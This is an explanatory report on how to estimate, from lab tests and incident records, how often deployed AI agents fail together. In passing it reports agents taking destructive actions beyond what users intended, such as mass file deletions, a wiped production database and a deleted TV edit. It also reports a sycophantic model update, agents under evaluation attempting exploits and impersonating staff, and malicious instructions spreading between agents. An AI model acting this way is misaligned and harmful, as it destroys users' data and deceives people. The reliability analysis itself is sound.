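# Inferring how far AI agents fail together from field incident data

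## What does it mean for AI agents to fail together?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as by running commands or changing files, as well as producing text. Businesses use agents to write software, serve customers and carry out transactions. Most of these agents run on models from a few developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of deployments that depend on three providers at over 80%. A flaw in one model can therefore cause failures at many businesses, sometimes within the same hour.

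Ordinary software has already produced a very large example of machines failing together. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software, and Windows machines that loaded it crashed. The company withdrew the update at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), and machines that were offline for those 78 minutes were unaffected. The update hit 8.5 million devices, by the count in Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Falcon is not an AI agent, but developers of AI models also push changes from one place to all their customers, often without the customers doing anything.

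Many of the agent mistakes that reach the news look quite different from agents failing together. The two accidents described here, for example, each affected one customer. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that an agent in Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI developer Anthropic, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. The agent had mishandled Windows junctions, a kind of link between folders, according to *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (SC Media UK). Another agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

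Suppose that 10,000 customers suffer 3,650 failures in a year. Ten unrelated mistakes a day would produce that total, and so would one bad update that causes all 3,650 failures within an hour. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, one per thousand customers per day. A support desk that can handle twenty cases a day could easily keep up with the scattered mistakes, but it could help only twenty of the 3,650 affected customers on the day of the update.

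### Deployments, incidents and exposure

A deployment is one customer's installation of an agent, with its own permissions, data and settings. Two deployments can run the same model but differ in most of the factors that determine whether a mistake does damage.

An incident is an event in which a deployed agent causes harm or takes an action that nobody authorised. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a narrower definition, which covers only events that directly or indirectly cause harm. It quotes the OECD's list of harms, which includes injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and damaged property. Under the OECD's wording, an unauthorised action that does no harm is at most a "hazard". A record of harms alone therefore leaves out the occasions when the same fault happened to do no harm.

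Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred, counted in deployments, task-hours, tool calls or miles. If incidents double in a month, the agent may have become worse, or it may have been used twice as much. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an example from self-driving cars on test in California, where the ranking of manufacturers by how many times their cars dropped out of autonomous mode changes when those events are counted per mile.

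Each deployment is scored 1 on a day it fails and 0 on a day it does not. The failure correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two deployments' scores over the same days. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same days. The definition has to specify the length of the scoring period, here a day, because failures two days apart can fall in the same week.

### Why a tiny correlation matters

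Let each of n deployments fail with probability p on a given day, and let every pair have the same ρ. The expected number of failures is n·p whatever ρ is, because averages add up regardless of dependence. Variances do not. Each deployment contributes p(1−p), and each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of ρ·p(1−p), so the variance of the day's total is

n·p(1−p)·[1 + (n−1)ρ].

The bracket is the dispersion index, F: the variance of the count divided by the variance that independent failures would give. For 10,000 deployments and a daily failure probability of 0.001, the formula gives:

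| ρ | Mean failures per day | F | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 101 | 31.8 |

Correlations of this size are too small to notice by watching two deployments. If each fails on a given day with probability p = 0.001, and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail that day with probability p² + ρ·p(1−p). That is one day in a million under independence, two in a million at ρ = 0.001, and eleven in a million at ρ = 0.01. Even at ρ = 0.01, the two fail together only about once in 250 years. But 10,000 deployments form nearly 50 million pairs, so the expected number of pairs failing together on a given day rises from 50 under independence to 100 at ρ = 0.001 and roughly 550 at ρ = 0.01. As a rule of thumb, once the number of deployments exceeds 1/ρ, correlation contributes more to the variance in daily failures than the deployments'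 independent variation does. At ρ = 0.001, that takes only about a thousand deployments.

Adding customers does not average out correlated failures either. If failures are independent, the share of deployments that fail on a given day approaches p as n grows. If they are correlated, the standard deviation of that share never falls below √(ρ·p(1−p)), which at p = ρ = 0.001 is about as large as p itself. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a related result for the size of the harm. Their model gives each agent an independent harm plus a shock that hits the whole fleet with some small probability. They then calculate expected shortfall, the average harm over the worst outcomes. As the fleet grows, the independent part shrinks to its mean, but the shock's contribution remains. For example, a shock of size 100 with a 1% chance adds 1 to the average harm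 and 20 to the average of the worst 5% of cases, however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative and call calibration to real deployment data the central open problem.

The correlation ρ measures how much failures cluster on average, but it does not determine how many deployments fail on the worst day. A correlation of about 0.001 results if, on one day in a hundred, an extra 100 of the 10,000 deployments fail. It also results if all 10,000 fail together once in a million days, because the variance is nearly the same. Several years of records would very probably contain a few of the smaller events and none of the larger ones.

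### Where clusters come from

A common cause is one underlying fault or event that makes several deployments fail. If it affects many of them at about the same time, as the CrowdStrike update did, it is a common shock. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from AI models, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, which made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

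Some common shocks are harder to see. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that lowered the quality of Claude Code's work. One reduced the default amount of reasoning. Another had a bug that, once a session had been idle for over an hour, kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning. The third was an instruction to be brief. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface noticed nothing, because the faults were in the product around the model. These losses of quality were mostly not incidents in the sense above, but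 an update that made an agent destructive could affect users just as unevenly.

A shared weakness is a flaw that is always present in many deployments and that similar inputs trigger at different times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted files for "a handful" of users in July 2026. *Directory Change Triggered Failure* names two of them, the investor Matt Shumer, who lost almost all the files on a Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos, who lost a production database. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the deletions usually happened when the user had granted full access and was running the agent without a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what it can touch). In these cases, he said, the model tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory, then deleted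 the directory by mistake. The model version and the permissive settings were coupling factors, which are features that deployments share and through which one cause can affect them all.

Common shocks and shared weaknesses look different in incident data. A shock causes a spike in the daily count. A weakness that is present every day, and that customers stumble on independently, raises the failure probability p for all of them but leaves the correlation ρ, measured day by day, near zero. The daily counts then look like pure chance, so an analyst who looks only at timing will miss the weakness. Comparing reports across customers can reveal it, because unconnected businesses report the same odd deletion under the same settings on the same model version. The correlation also reappears when failures are counted over the lifetime of whole versions, since these failures occur only in versions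 with the flaw.

The line between the two can also shift with how developers release updates. After its outage, CrowdStrike planned to release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and Anthropic also promised more gradual rollouts. Staging limits the damage and gives a developer time to stop the release. It also spreads a common shock over days or weeks, which probably makes the shock harder to detect in the incident record.

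Contagion means that one failure makes another more likely, as when an agent passes a bad output to a second agent. Nagaraj and Lee describe it with a branching ratio, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises. If the ratio is below 1, an outbreak dies out. One failure leads to about two in total at a ratio of 0.5, and about ten at 0.9. If the ratio is above 1, the outbreak can spread to a large part of the fleet. Using different models protects the fleet less than it may seem to, because one agent can persuade another to do something harmful without exploiting a technical flaw. Failures caused by contagion should occur in sequence, along the links between agents. There is little evidence of contagion so far. Trout and colleagues know of malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, but only as proofs of concept, and they know of no major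 loss from them.

Independent failures can also cluster by chance. With a mean of ten failures a day and ρ = 0, a day with twenty or more still occurs about once a year. On 3 September 2026, outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers identified no common cause, so the overlap could have been a coincidence or the result of a dependency that nobody had spotted.

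Reports can cluster even when failures do not. Lemos's complaint about GPT-5.6 appeared shortly after Shumer's, and a widely read complaint tends to prompt others. A rise in reports caused by publicity or a new search of old records, rather than by more failures, is called stimulated reporting.

### Who needs the number

Operators need to know how correlated their agents' errors are whenever they rely on redundancy. If one agent checks another's work, and each has a one in a thousand chance of getting a case wrong, both will get it wrong once in a million cases if their errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.01, this happens eleven times as often. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying reliabilities for this reason. Using models from different providers may not help much. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, for agents in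 financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

An insurer needs enough money to cover bad days as well as average ones. To cover a day three standard deviations worse than average, an insurer of the 10,000 deployments above needs funds for about 20 claims if ρ is zero and about 105 if ρ is 0.01. Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently manage this risk by excluding some shared losses, such as large outages at model providers, and by capping policies in the tens of millions of dollars. They add that the risk may be smaller than market concentration suggests, because each provider runs several model families that fail in different ways and most application developers keep a backup with a rival provider. We would need to measure ρ to know how much these factors reduce it.

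Regulators face a similar gap. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists correlated behaviour among agents, and dependence on a few cloud and model providers, as systemic risks. Nagaraj and Lee go further, arguing that monitoring cannot remove the shared part of the risk, so policy must limit dependence on any single model beforehand. Such limits would bring little benefit for their expense if ρ turned out to be negligible.

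Developers have the most urgent need to know whether failures share a cause. When a dozen complaints follow an update, a developer has to guess whether they do. If they do, each day of delay affects more customers. If they don't, withdrawing the update removes a working improvement and fixes nothing. CrowdStrike reverted its update in 78 minutes, because crashing machines are hard to mistake for noise. Anthropic's reduction in default reasoning stayed in place for 34 days.

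Agents that use the same base model or tools may fail together, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but evidence from deployed systems remains limited. Laboratory tests can supply some of the missing evidence by giving many agents the same tasks, but they can't reproduce every customer's permissions, data and update schedule. It is still unclear whether researchers can usefully estimate ρ, including the part that no laboratory test would reveal, from the timing of incidents in real use and their spread across customers.

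## What do laboratory tests measure, and what can only the field show?

A laboratory can measure how often two agents fail together by giving both the same many tasks and counting those on which one, both or neither fails. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) did this for 18,000 tasks in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, after registering their hypotheses and sample sizes. In each task, one agent handed its work to a second. The tasks were from retail and finance and included applying a refund policy and checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary code decided whether each agent had followed the rules, so no AI model's judgement affected the scores.

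The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The second ran on the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a Google model, with 6,000 missions for each pairing.

| Second agent's model | Both failed | Only first failed | Only second failed | Neither failed | Overlap | Correlation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 90.0% | 0.92 | 784 |
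| Different model, same vendor | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 73.6% | 0.75 | 131 |
| Different model, different vendor | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 79.4% | 0.82 | 107 |

Overlap is the number of missions on which both agents failed, divided by the number on which at least one failed. For two copies of one model it was 90.0%. Each copy failed on a little under 40% of missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 880 missions, but both failed on 2,177. The odds ratio compares the second agent's odds of failing when the first fails with its odds of failing when the first succeeds. A value of 1 means the failures are independent.

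Some of that overlap could be contagion, since a bad handoff makes the second agent's job harder. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran smaller experiments in which the agents never saw each other's output. In one of these, both copies in a pair still failed on 83% to 85% of the missions on which either failed. This result is the better guide to how often separate customers' agents fail together, since those agents usually don't exchange work.

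Changing the model reduced the association in every arrangement tested. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent further difference, contrary to one of the registered hypotheses. The experiment included only one substitute from each vendor, so it is weak evidence about vendors in general. The main result also concerns one small model on constructed tasks, with a failure rate that few businesses would accept. The substitutes differed from that model in both ability and training, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two.

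### From the same task to the same day

The correlation of 0.92 is not the ρ of the previous section. It compares two agents on the same mission, whereas ρ compares two deployments on the same day, when they are probably doing different work. Suppose two deployments face the same task on a given day with probability s, and unrelated tasks otherwise. Unrelated tasks add no covariance. If the correlation on a shared task is φ and both deployments fail equally often, then

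ρ = s·φ.

With φ = 0.9 and s = 0.001, ρ is 0.0009, which raises the dispersion index F from 1 to about 10 across 10,000 deployments. A laboratory can estimate φ, but s depends on what customers do with their agents.

### Comparing groups that fail at different rates

In the experiment, overlap rose from 73.6% for agents from the same vendor to 79.4% for agents from different vendors because of a difference in failure rates, although the rise appears to show that changing vendor makes joint failure more common. The smaller model from the same vendor failed on 51% of missions and its partner on 39%. Even if all the partner's failures had coincided with the smaller model's, their overlap could have reached only 39/51, or about 77%, so the observed 73.6% was close to the ceiling. The agents from different vendors failed at nearly equal rates, so their ceiling was 97%.

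The correlation coefficient has the same kind of ceiling and also reverses the order. The odds ratio avoids this problem because it doesn't change when a row or column of the two-by-two table of outcomes is multiplied by a constant. The two substitutes did not differ significantly in their odds ratios. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the reversal, but they report all the measures. The result for two copies of the same model holds on each measure.

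The ceiling matters more in the field, where failure rates can differ widely. If one deployment fails on one day in 1,000 and another on one day in 100,000, ρ can't exceed about 0.1, even if the safer deployment fails only on days when the other does. An analyst who compares ρ between cautious and careless customers could easily rank them in the wrong order.

### When more data makes a bound less reliable

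Suppose three agents each succeed on 60% of missions, and any two of them both succeed on 46.5%. These figures don't determine how often all three succeed. A common approach is to fit a one-factor Gaussian copula, a model in which a single hidden factor pushes all the agents towards success or failure together. The fitted model gives a rate of 39.2% for all three succeeding. But Bhardwaj and colleagues construct another pattern with the same individual and pairwise rates in which all three succeed only 33.0% of the time. All three then fail 26.5% of the time, compared with 20.4% under the fitted model.

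Suppose the second pattern is the true one, and an analyst uses the fitted model to calculate a lower bound that should be at or below the true success rate 95% of the time. With few missions, the margin of error is wide enough that the bound sometimes falls below the true rate of 33.0%. As the number of missions n grows, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the bound approaches 39.2%, which is too high. In simulations, the bound was valid in 36% of runs with 250 missions but only 1% of runs with 2,000. When the fitted model was correct, the bound was valid in 94% to 96% of runs at every sample size.

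Their remedy is to consider every pattern consistent with the measured rates and report the worst case. For four copies of one model, this method guaranteed a joint success rate of at least 25% from individual and pairwise results. Adding results for groups of three raised that minimum to 41%, and the observed rate was 53%. Field data should therefore include how many customers each event affected, because a table of pairs omits the information that matters most for large events.

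Real models show a similar gap. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All the models failed on 17 problems (5.2%), while dependence models fitted to the pairwise results predicted about 2%. The prediction was accurate for two models but got worse as Chen added more, which suggests that extrapolating from pairs to thousands of deployments may be unreliable. However, 17 problems is a small number, and the models were only answering questions, without tools. The results also depended on the question format. The models all failed on ten of 79 science questions when they had to write their own answers, but on none when the questions were multiple-choice.

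### Reliability metrics and the mix of tasks

Most reliability tests measure one agent at a time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on twelve metrics of whether an agent repeats its results, copes with disturbances, recognises when it is likely to fail and avoids serious harm. It found that reliability improved only slightly overall across 24 months of model releases. None of the twelve metrics measures whether separate deployments fail together.

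Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency bears indirectly on whether agents fail together. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate over repeated runs, so an agent that always fails a task scores as highly as one that always succeeds. Two copies of a perfectly consistent agent would fail on exactly the same tasks.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this kind of consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs. It can also be read as the correlation between two runs of the same task. On the hardest tasks in a test of general assistants, it was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. Mustahsan and colleagues treat the increase as an improvement, and it is one for a single user. GPT-5 also failed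 far less often, but its remaining failures were more likely to be ones that every copy would share.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, model shared failures directly. Three agents on different models read web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and vote on which hazard statements apply to a substance. A beta factor sets what share of the best agent's failure probability comes from causes that defeat all three agents at once. The model treats the rest of each agent's failures as independent. Tunctürk and colleagues assume values for this factor rather than estimating it. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the upper estimate of the vote's failure probability from 6.2% to 7.2%. The effect was small because the best agent rarely failed, so few failures could be shared.

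Tunctürk and colleagues also treat the mix of tasks as uncertain. An agent's failure rate depends on whether a substance has one hazard statement or several, and a business may not know how often each kind will come up. Their basic calculation assumes that 20% of substances have one statement. When they let that share vary from 5% to 35%, the range of the vote's estimated failure probability widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

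Their data cover only nine substances, so they give little evidence of how often the agents fail together. The two weaker agents never failed on the same substance, but with so few substances that would happen by chance more than half the time. The vote failed only once, after a server error removed one agent and one of the remaining two left out a statement.

### What a test holds fixed

Tests often discard server errors of that kind. Tunctürk and colleagues excluded three lost calls from the agents' individual scores, and Bhardwaj and colleagues dropped missions that ended in transport errors. This makes sense when the aim is to judge a model, but it leaves out a type of failure that can affect thousands of customers in the same minute.

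Bhardwaj and colleagues ran all their experiments in about four hours on one day, with frozen settings. Although the agents failed together on most of the hard missions, their failures barely clustered in time. Clustering raised the variance by at most 15% over what independent missions would give. In the field, developers, suppliers, customers and attackers all change the conditions, often for many deployments at once. The table lists the expected trace of each change.

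| What varies in the field | Expected trace in incident data |
|---|---|
| Many customers receive a new model version together | Incidents rise at the release and stay high until a fix. Customers still on the old version show no rise. |
| The provider's servers fail or return errors | A short spike among customers doing unrelated work, ending when service recovers. |
| A third-party tool changes or breaks | Incidents follow the tool, including among customers whose agents run on different models. |
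| Customers receive similar inputs in the same week | A cluster in one industry or around one date, such as a tax deadline, with no software change. |
| Attackers target many agents in one campaign | The same malicious text or source turns up in the logs of unconnected customers. |
| Customers keep the same default permissions | Similar damage at scattered times, concentrated among customers who never changed the defaults. |

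Dates alone would not reveal several of these traces. If a version that causes more failures reaches customers over several weeks, incidents rise slowly by calendar date but jump sharply when an analyst counts days from each customer's update. That count requires a record of who ran which version and when. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their guarantees to the versions they tested, so the laboratory evidence stops applying after an upgrade, just when a common shock is most likely.

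Signs of tool changes may appear before any harm occurs. Pan and colleagues list bursts of tool errors and unusually long task runs as warning signs. For excessive permissions, they list attempts to reach credentials or make destructive changes. Counting such attempts would give an analyst many more events than counting harms alone. But timing alone would not reveal the effect of default permissions, a shared weakness.

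Similar inputs raise s in the formula above, and they are the easiest of these causes to overlook because nothing in the software has changed. If a new invoice format reached one in ten pairs of customers on the same day, and agents failed on it as consistently as in the laboratory, ρ for that day would be about 0.09, a hundred times the value in the earlier example.

A laboratory could imitate most of these events. Rabanser and colleagues already inject faults into tool calls and change data formats, though they leave out deliberate attacks. A larger test could break one tool for a thousand agents at once and count how many did damage. This would show how agents respond to a shock, but ρ also depends on how often such shocks happen and how many customers rely on the tool, which the test would not show.

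### What a test sees and the field misses

A large advantage of laboratory tests is that they record successes. In the experiment with two copies of one model, Bhardwaj and colleagues knew that both agents succeeded on 3,582 missions. Incident reports don't include this count. Without it, an analyst can still calculate the overlap, which uses only missions with a failure, but not the correlation or the odds ratio. The overlap can rank groups in the wrong order, and the measure that corrects for this requires the missing count.

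In a laboratory test, researchers also know how much data is missing. In a side experiment with a model from Meta, Bhardwaj and colleagues planned 2,000 missions but could score only 635, mostly because the model returned empty responses. They warn that the lost missions may have been the ones most likely to fail, and treat the result as weak evidence. In the field, if customers leave two-thirds of their incidents unreported, there is no record of what is missing.

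Finally, experimenters decide which agents share a model. Bhardwaj and colleagues kept one pair of agents unchanged while they swapped the model of a third, and the association within that pair did not change significantly in any of 15 comparisons. This makes it less likely that something other than the swap caused the differences they found elsewhere. In the field, customers choose their own models. Two banks that choose the same model may also have similar work, similar software and the same consultants, and any of these, as well as the model, could make their agents fail together.

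## What do today's incident records contain?

To estimate ρ from the field, an analyst needs to know which deployments failed and when, and how many did not fail. Several fields in an incident record would help. The time of occurrence shows which failures fell on the same day. Comparing it with the time of report shows how long reports take to arrive, and so how incomplete the latest weeks of the record are. A customer identifier, which can be anonymous, distinguishes ten failures at one business from one failure at each of ten. The model version and the agent's tools and permissions are coupling factors, so recording them shows what the failed deployments had in common. The root cause, if known, shows whether failures on the same day were related.

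The seventh field is exposure, and leaving it out can make independent failures look correlated. Suppose 10,000 deployments have no common cause of failure, but businesses use their agents mostly on working days, so an average of 13 fail on each weekday and 2.5 on each day of the weekend. The overall mean is still 10 a day, but the weekly pattern adds 22.5 to the variance, which raises it from 10 to 32.5 and the dispersion index F from 1 to 3.25. An analyst with no usage data would estimate ρ at about 0.0002 and might look for a shared flaw.

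The same incidents also give different rates depending on the unit of exposure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes three units for AI in hospitals: each model output, each clinical decision made with the model's help, or each patient visit in which the model is active. For agents, the corresponding units are tool calls, tasks and deployments. Suppose incidents double from 10 to 20 in a month, while deployments grow from 10,000 to 12,000 and tool calls from 50 million to 150 million. The rate per deployment rises by two-thirds, but the rate per tool call falls by a third.

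Five kinds of record could supply some of these fields. The table shows what an analyst could reasonably expect from each.

| | Public registries | Status pages and post-incident reports | Providers' usage logs | Mandatory reports | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of occurrence | Usually, sometimes approximate | Yes, often to the minute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time of report | Yes | Yes | Only with complaints attached | Yes | Yes |
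| Customer | Sometimes, but many victims can share one entry | Rarely | Yes, by account | Varies | Yes, for one insurer's policyholders |
| Model version | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Probably, if someone investigates | Only if the claim turns on it |
| Tools and permissions | Rarely | Sometimes | Tools yes, permissions partly | Probably, if someone investigates | Only if the claim turns on them |
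| Exposure | No | No | Yes | No | Number of policies, not amount of use |
| Root cause | Sometimes | Often | Only after investigation | Often | Sometimes |
| Who sees it | Everyone | Everyone | The provider | Regulators | The insurer |
| What it could support | A list of the ways agents fail | Dates of known common shocks | ρ among one provider's customers | A minimum count of severe events | Spread of insured losses |

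### Public registries

On 17 June 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*) counted 1,505 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 2,249 in AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies. By mid-November the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1828, though the numbering is not an exact count. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 entries at the start of December.

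These totals count different things. An entry in the AI Incident Database gathers several reports of one incident. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives a total of 6,173 reports in May, roughly four per incident. An entry in the OECD monitor is a cluster of news articles about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor's entries cover hazards as well as incidents, and those for 1 December 2026 include a forecast that AI will make asset prices collapse and a plan for a data centre in orbit.

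The clustering also makes mistakes that would affect a correlation estimate. One OECD entry from that day combines a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in the UK with real attacks on the Canadian government. A separate entry describes what appears to be the same Canadian breach. Anyone counting entries would link two unrelated events and count one of them twice.

Editors also create clusters. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns that concentrations among them partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, twelve consecutive entries (1513 to 1524) concern fake or manipulated media in Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports around an election there and then went back through the local press. The entries look like a burst when sorted by the date they were added, but the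 incidents occurred over nine months, from August 2025 to May 2026. This is an example of stimulated reporting. Only 11 of the 148 incidents fall in the group that covers agents and cybersecurity.

The choice of registry also determines which incidents an analyst sees. Wang and colleagues looked for titles containing the word "agent" and found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with six incidents in both. They note that neither registry has a field for how independently the agent was working, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone had to approve those actions. An analyst therefore can't tell from these registries whether two customers had the same permissive settings or opposite ones.

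Some entries do name the model version. Wang and colleagues cite two from the AI Incident Database in which the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. One agent reportedly deleted a company's production database, and the other removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The two failures have little in common besides the model version. People outside Anthropic can't say how many agents were running on that version, so they can't tell whether two such reports are more than chance would produce.

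### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a catalogue specifically for agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including existing databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations and court records, and found 602 candidates. A curator compared identifiers, sources, dates and titles and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The team excluded a further 52 leads from every statistic because it could not retrieve a source for them.

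Every record includes a supporting quotation from a source. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked them all but could see the first's decisions, so there is no measure of how often two people labeling independently would agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

Fewer than half of the records describe something that went wrong in real use:

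| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures without an adversary are the closest match to the accidents this report covers. They include destructive commands, publications nobody had asked for, and faults in controlling physical machines. Laboratory tests can easily miss such cases. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 agent tests, and found that every test involves an attacker's instructions. But 92 records across many products over more than four and a half years is fewer than two a month, which is far too few to estimate a daily correlation.

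The records also lack the fields needed to connect one failure to another. The agent's tool access is unknown in all 487 records, and in 390 it is unclear from the sources whether a safeguard worked. Dates vary in precision, so some failures can't be assigned to a particular day.

Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate failure rates, for sound reasons. The registry contains only events that somebody chose to publish, with no count of the agents that ran without trouble, and publishers seldom mention safeguards that hold. They give an example of how easily the numbers can be misread. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involve real harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants. The two groups contain different types of records, so this gap is not good evidence that autonomy is dangerous. Most of the records about assistants are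 vulnerability reports or demonstrations, which hardly ever involve harm, whereas over half of those about fully autonomous agents come from real attacks and failures. When the researchers gave each level of autonomy the same mix of record types, across the whole catalogue, the shares for the four levels ranged only from 34% to 45%. These adjusted figures are also rough, because some of the underlying groups contain just one or two records.

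### One record, many victims

A more basic obstacle is that Kumar and colleagues' registry has one record for each event or campaign, however many customers it affects. One record covers a demonstration in which researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented, and another covers more than 30,000 downloads. In the AI Incident Database, one incident likewise covers the takeovers of several prominent Instagram accounts with the help of Meta's support bot, and another covers Discord's automated moderation system wrongly banning over 8,000 users.

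Recording a shared failure as one event can reduce an estimate of ρ to zero. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 deployments fail independently on an average day, and that on four days in the year a bad update causes another 100 to fail. If we count failures by customer, the mean is 11.1 a day and the variance is about 118, so F is about 11 and ρ about 0.001. If a registry records each update as one event, those four days have about 11 records each instead of about 110. F then falls to 1.0 and ρ to zero, although the same deployments failed.

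Merging is still the right choice for the registry's purpose. If twenty newspapers cover one deleted database and each article becomes a record, the failure appears to have hit twenty customers, which would inflate ρ. A registry could avoid both errors by merging reports of the same victim while storing the number of victims and the date each was affected. Kumar and colleagues list which candidates they merged into each record, so an analyst could undo some of the merging, but this would recover only victims whose cases were reported separately.

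### How sources make records depend on each other

The registry contains a measurable correlation, but it is in how incidents are reported. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 81 (24%) involve real harm. If the records were independent, the 95% interval for that share would be 20% to 29%.

But many of the records come from the same few publishers. The largest source, a security research site, supplied 75 of them, none of which involves real harm. Kumar and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole sources. They sampled websites at random, with replacement, took all the records from each one, and recalculated the share with harm. They repeated this 10,000 times. The share fell when a sample included the large site two or three times and rose when a sample left it out. The interval widened to between 15% and 38%.

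An interval 2.5 times as wide implies a variance about six times as large, so the 336 records are about as informative as 50 independent ones. The equivalent number may be even lower, because records from different websites can describe the same campaign or come from the same research team.

The same dependence would distort an analysis of timing. If one researcher publishes thirty findings in a month, the registry shows a burst that is unrelated to agents failing together. An analyst estimating F could resample by source to allow for the dependence, but the interval would probably be too wide to be useful.

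### Status pages and post-incident reports

Providers' status pages list when a service failed and when it recovered. Post-incident reports add causes, and sometimes times to the minute, as CrowdStrike's did. Neither usually identifies the customers affected, so an analyst can't estimate ρ directly from them. But an analyst who has another record of failures could use them to find the dates of known common shocks and check whether failures rose on those dates.

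This works only for faults that the provider has noticed. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, the provider's servers are usually working normally, so the status page shows no problem. Slow declines in quality, such as the one in Claude Code, are also hard to date.

Reports from the victims of an incident can lack the model version even when they are detailed. In late October 2026, agents under evaluation by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's report describes three events, which the AI Incident Database lists together as incident 1828. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as publicly available models, but Epoch AI named none because it had not verified which ones they were. Readers therefore can't tell whether one model was responsible for all three events.

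### What only the provider can see

When customers use a model through its provider's servers, only the provider sees all of their activity. Each customer sees its own failures, and journalists and regulators see what customers disclose. The provider's logs also cover the accounts where nothing went wrong, so they could supply the exposure data that the public records lack, along with the exact model version.

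Logs alone would not be enough. A log may show that an agent deleted a folder but not whether the customer wanted it to. The customer's complaint provides that information. Ezell and colleagues note that users of OpenAI's products can attach a conversation's identifier to their feedback, which lets staff find the matching log. Customers may also be the only ones who know what permissions they gave the agent or what software was on the machine. For some approved customers, the provider has agreed to keep no logs by default. And when a developer releases a model for download, customers can run it on their own machines, so nobody sees all the logs.

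Providers also delete logs. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Under that default, a provider that discovers a flaw 60 days after releasing a version has already deleted the unflagged logs from the first 30 days, when most customers may have switched to that version. A provider could avoid this loss by keeping a daily count of active accounts for each version, tool and permission setting. These counts would take up little space and contain none of the customers' text.

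Ezell and colleagues divide the information about an incident into what belongs in the report and what developers should keep in case investigators ask for it:

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Model and system | Exact versions, public documentation, settings that are not sensitive | Log of changes to training, data and surrounding software |
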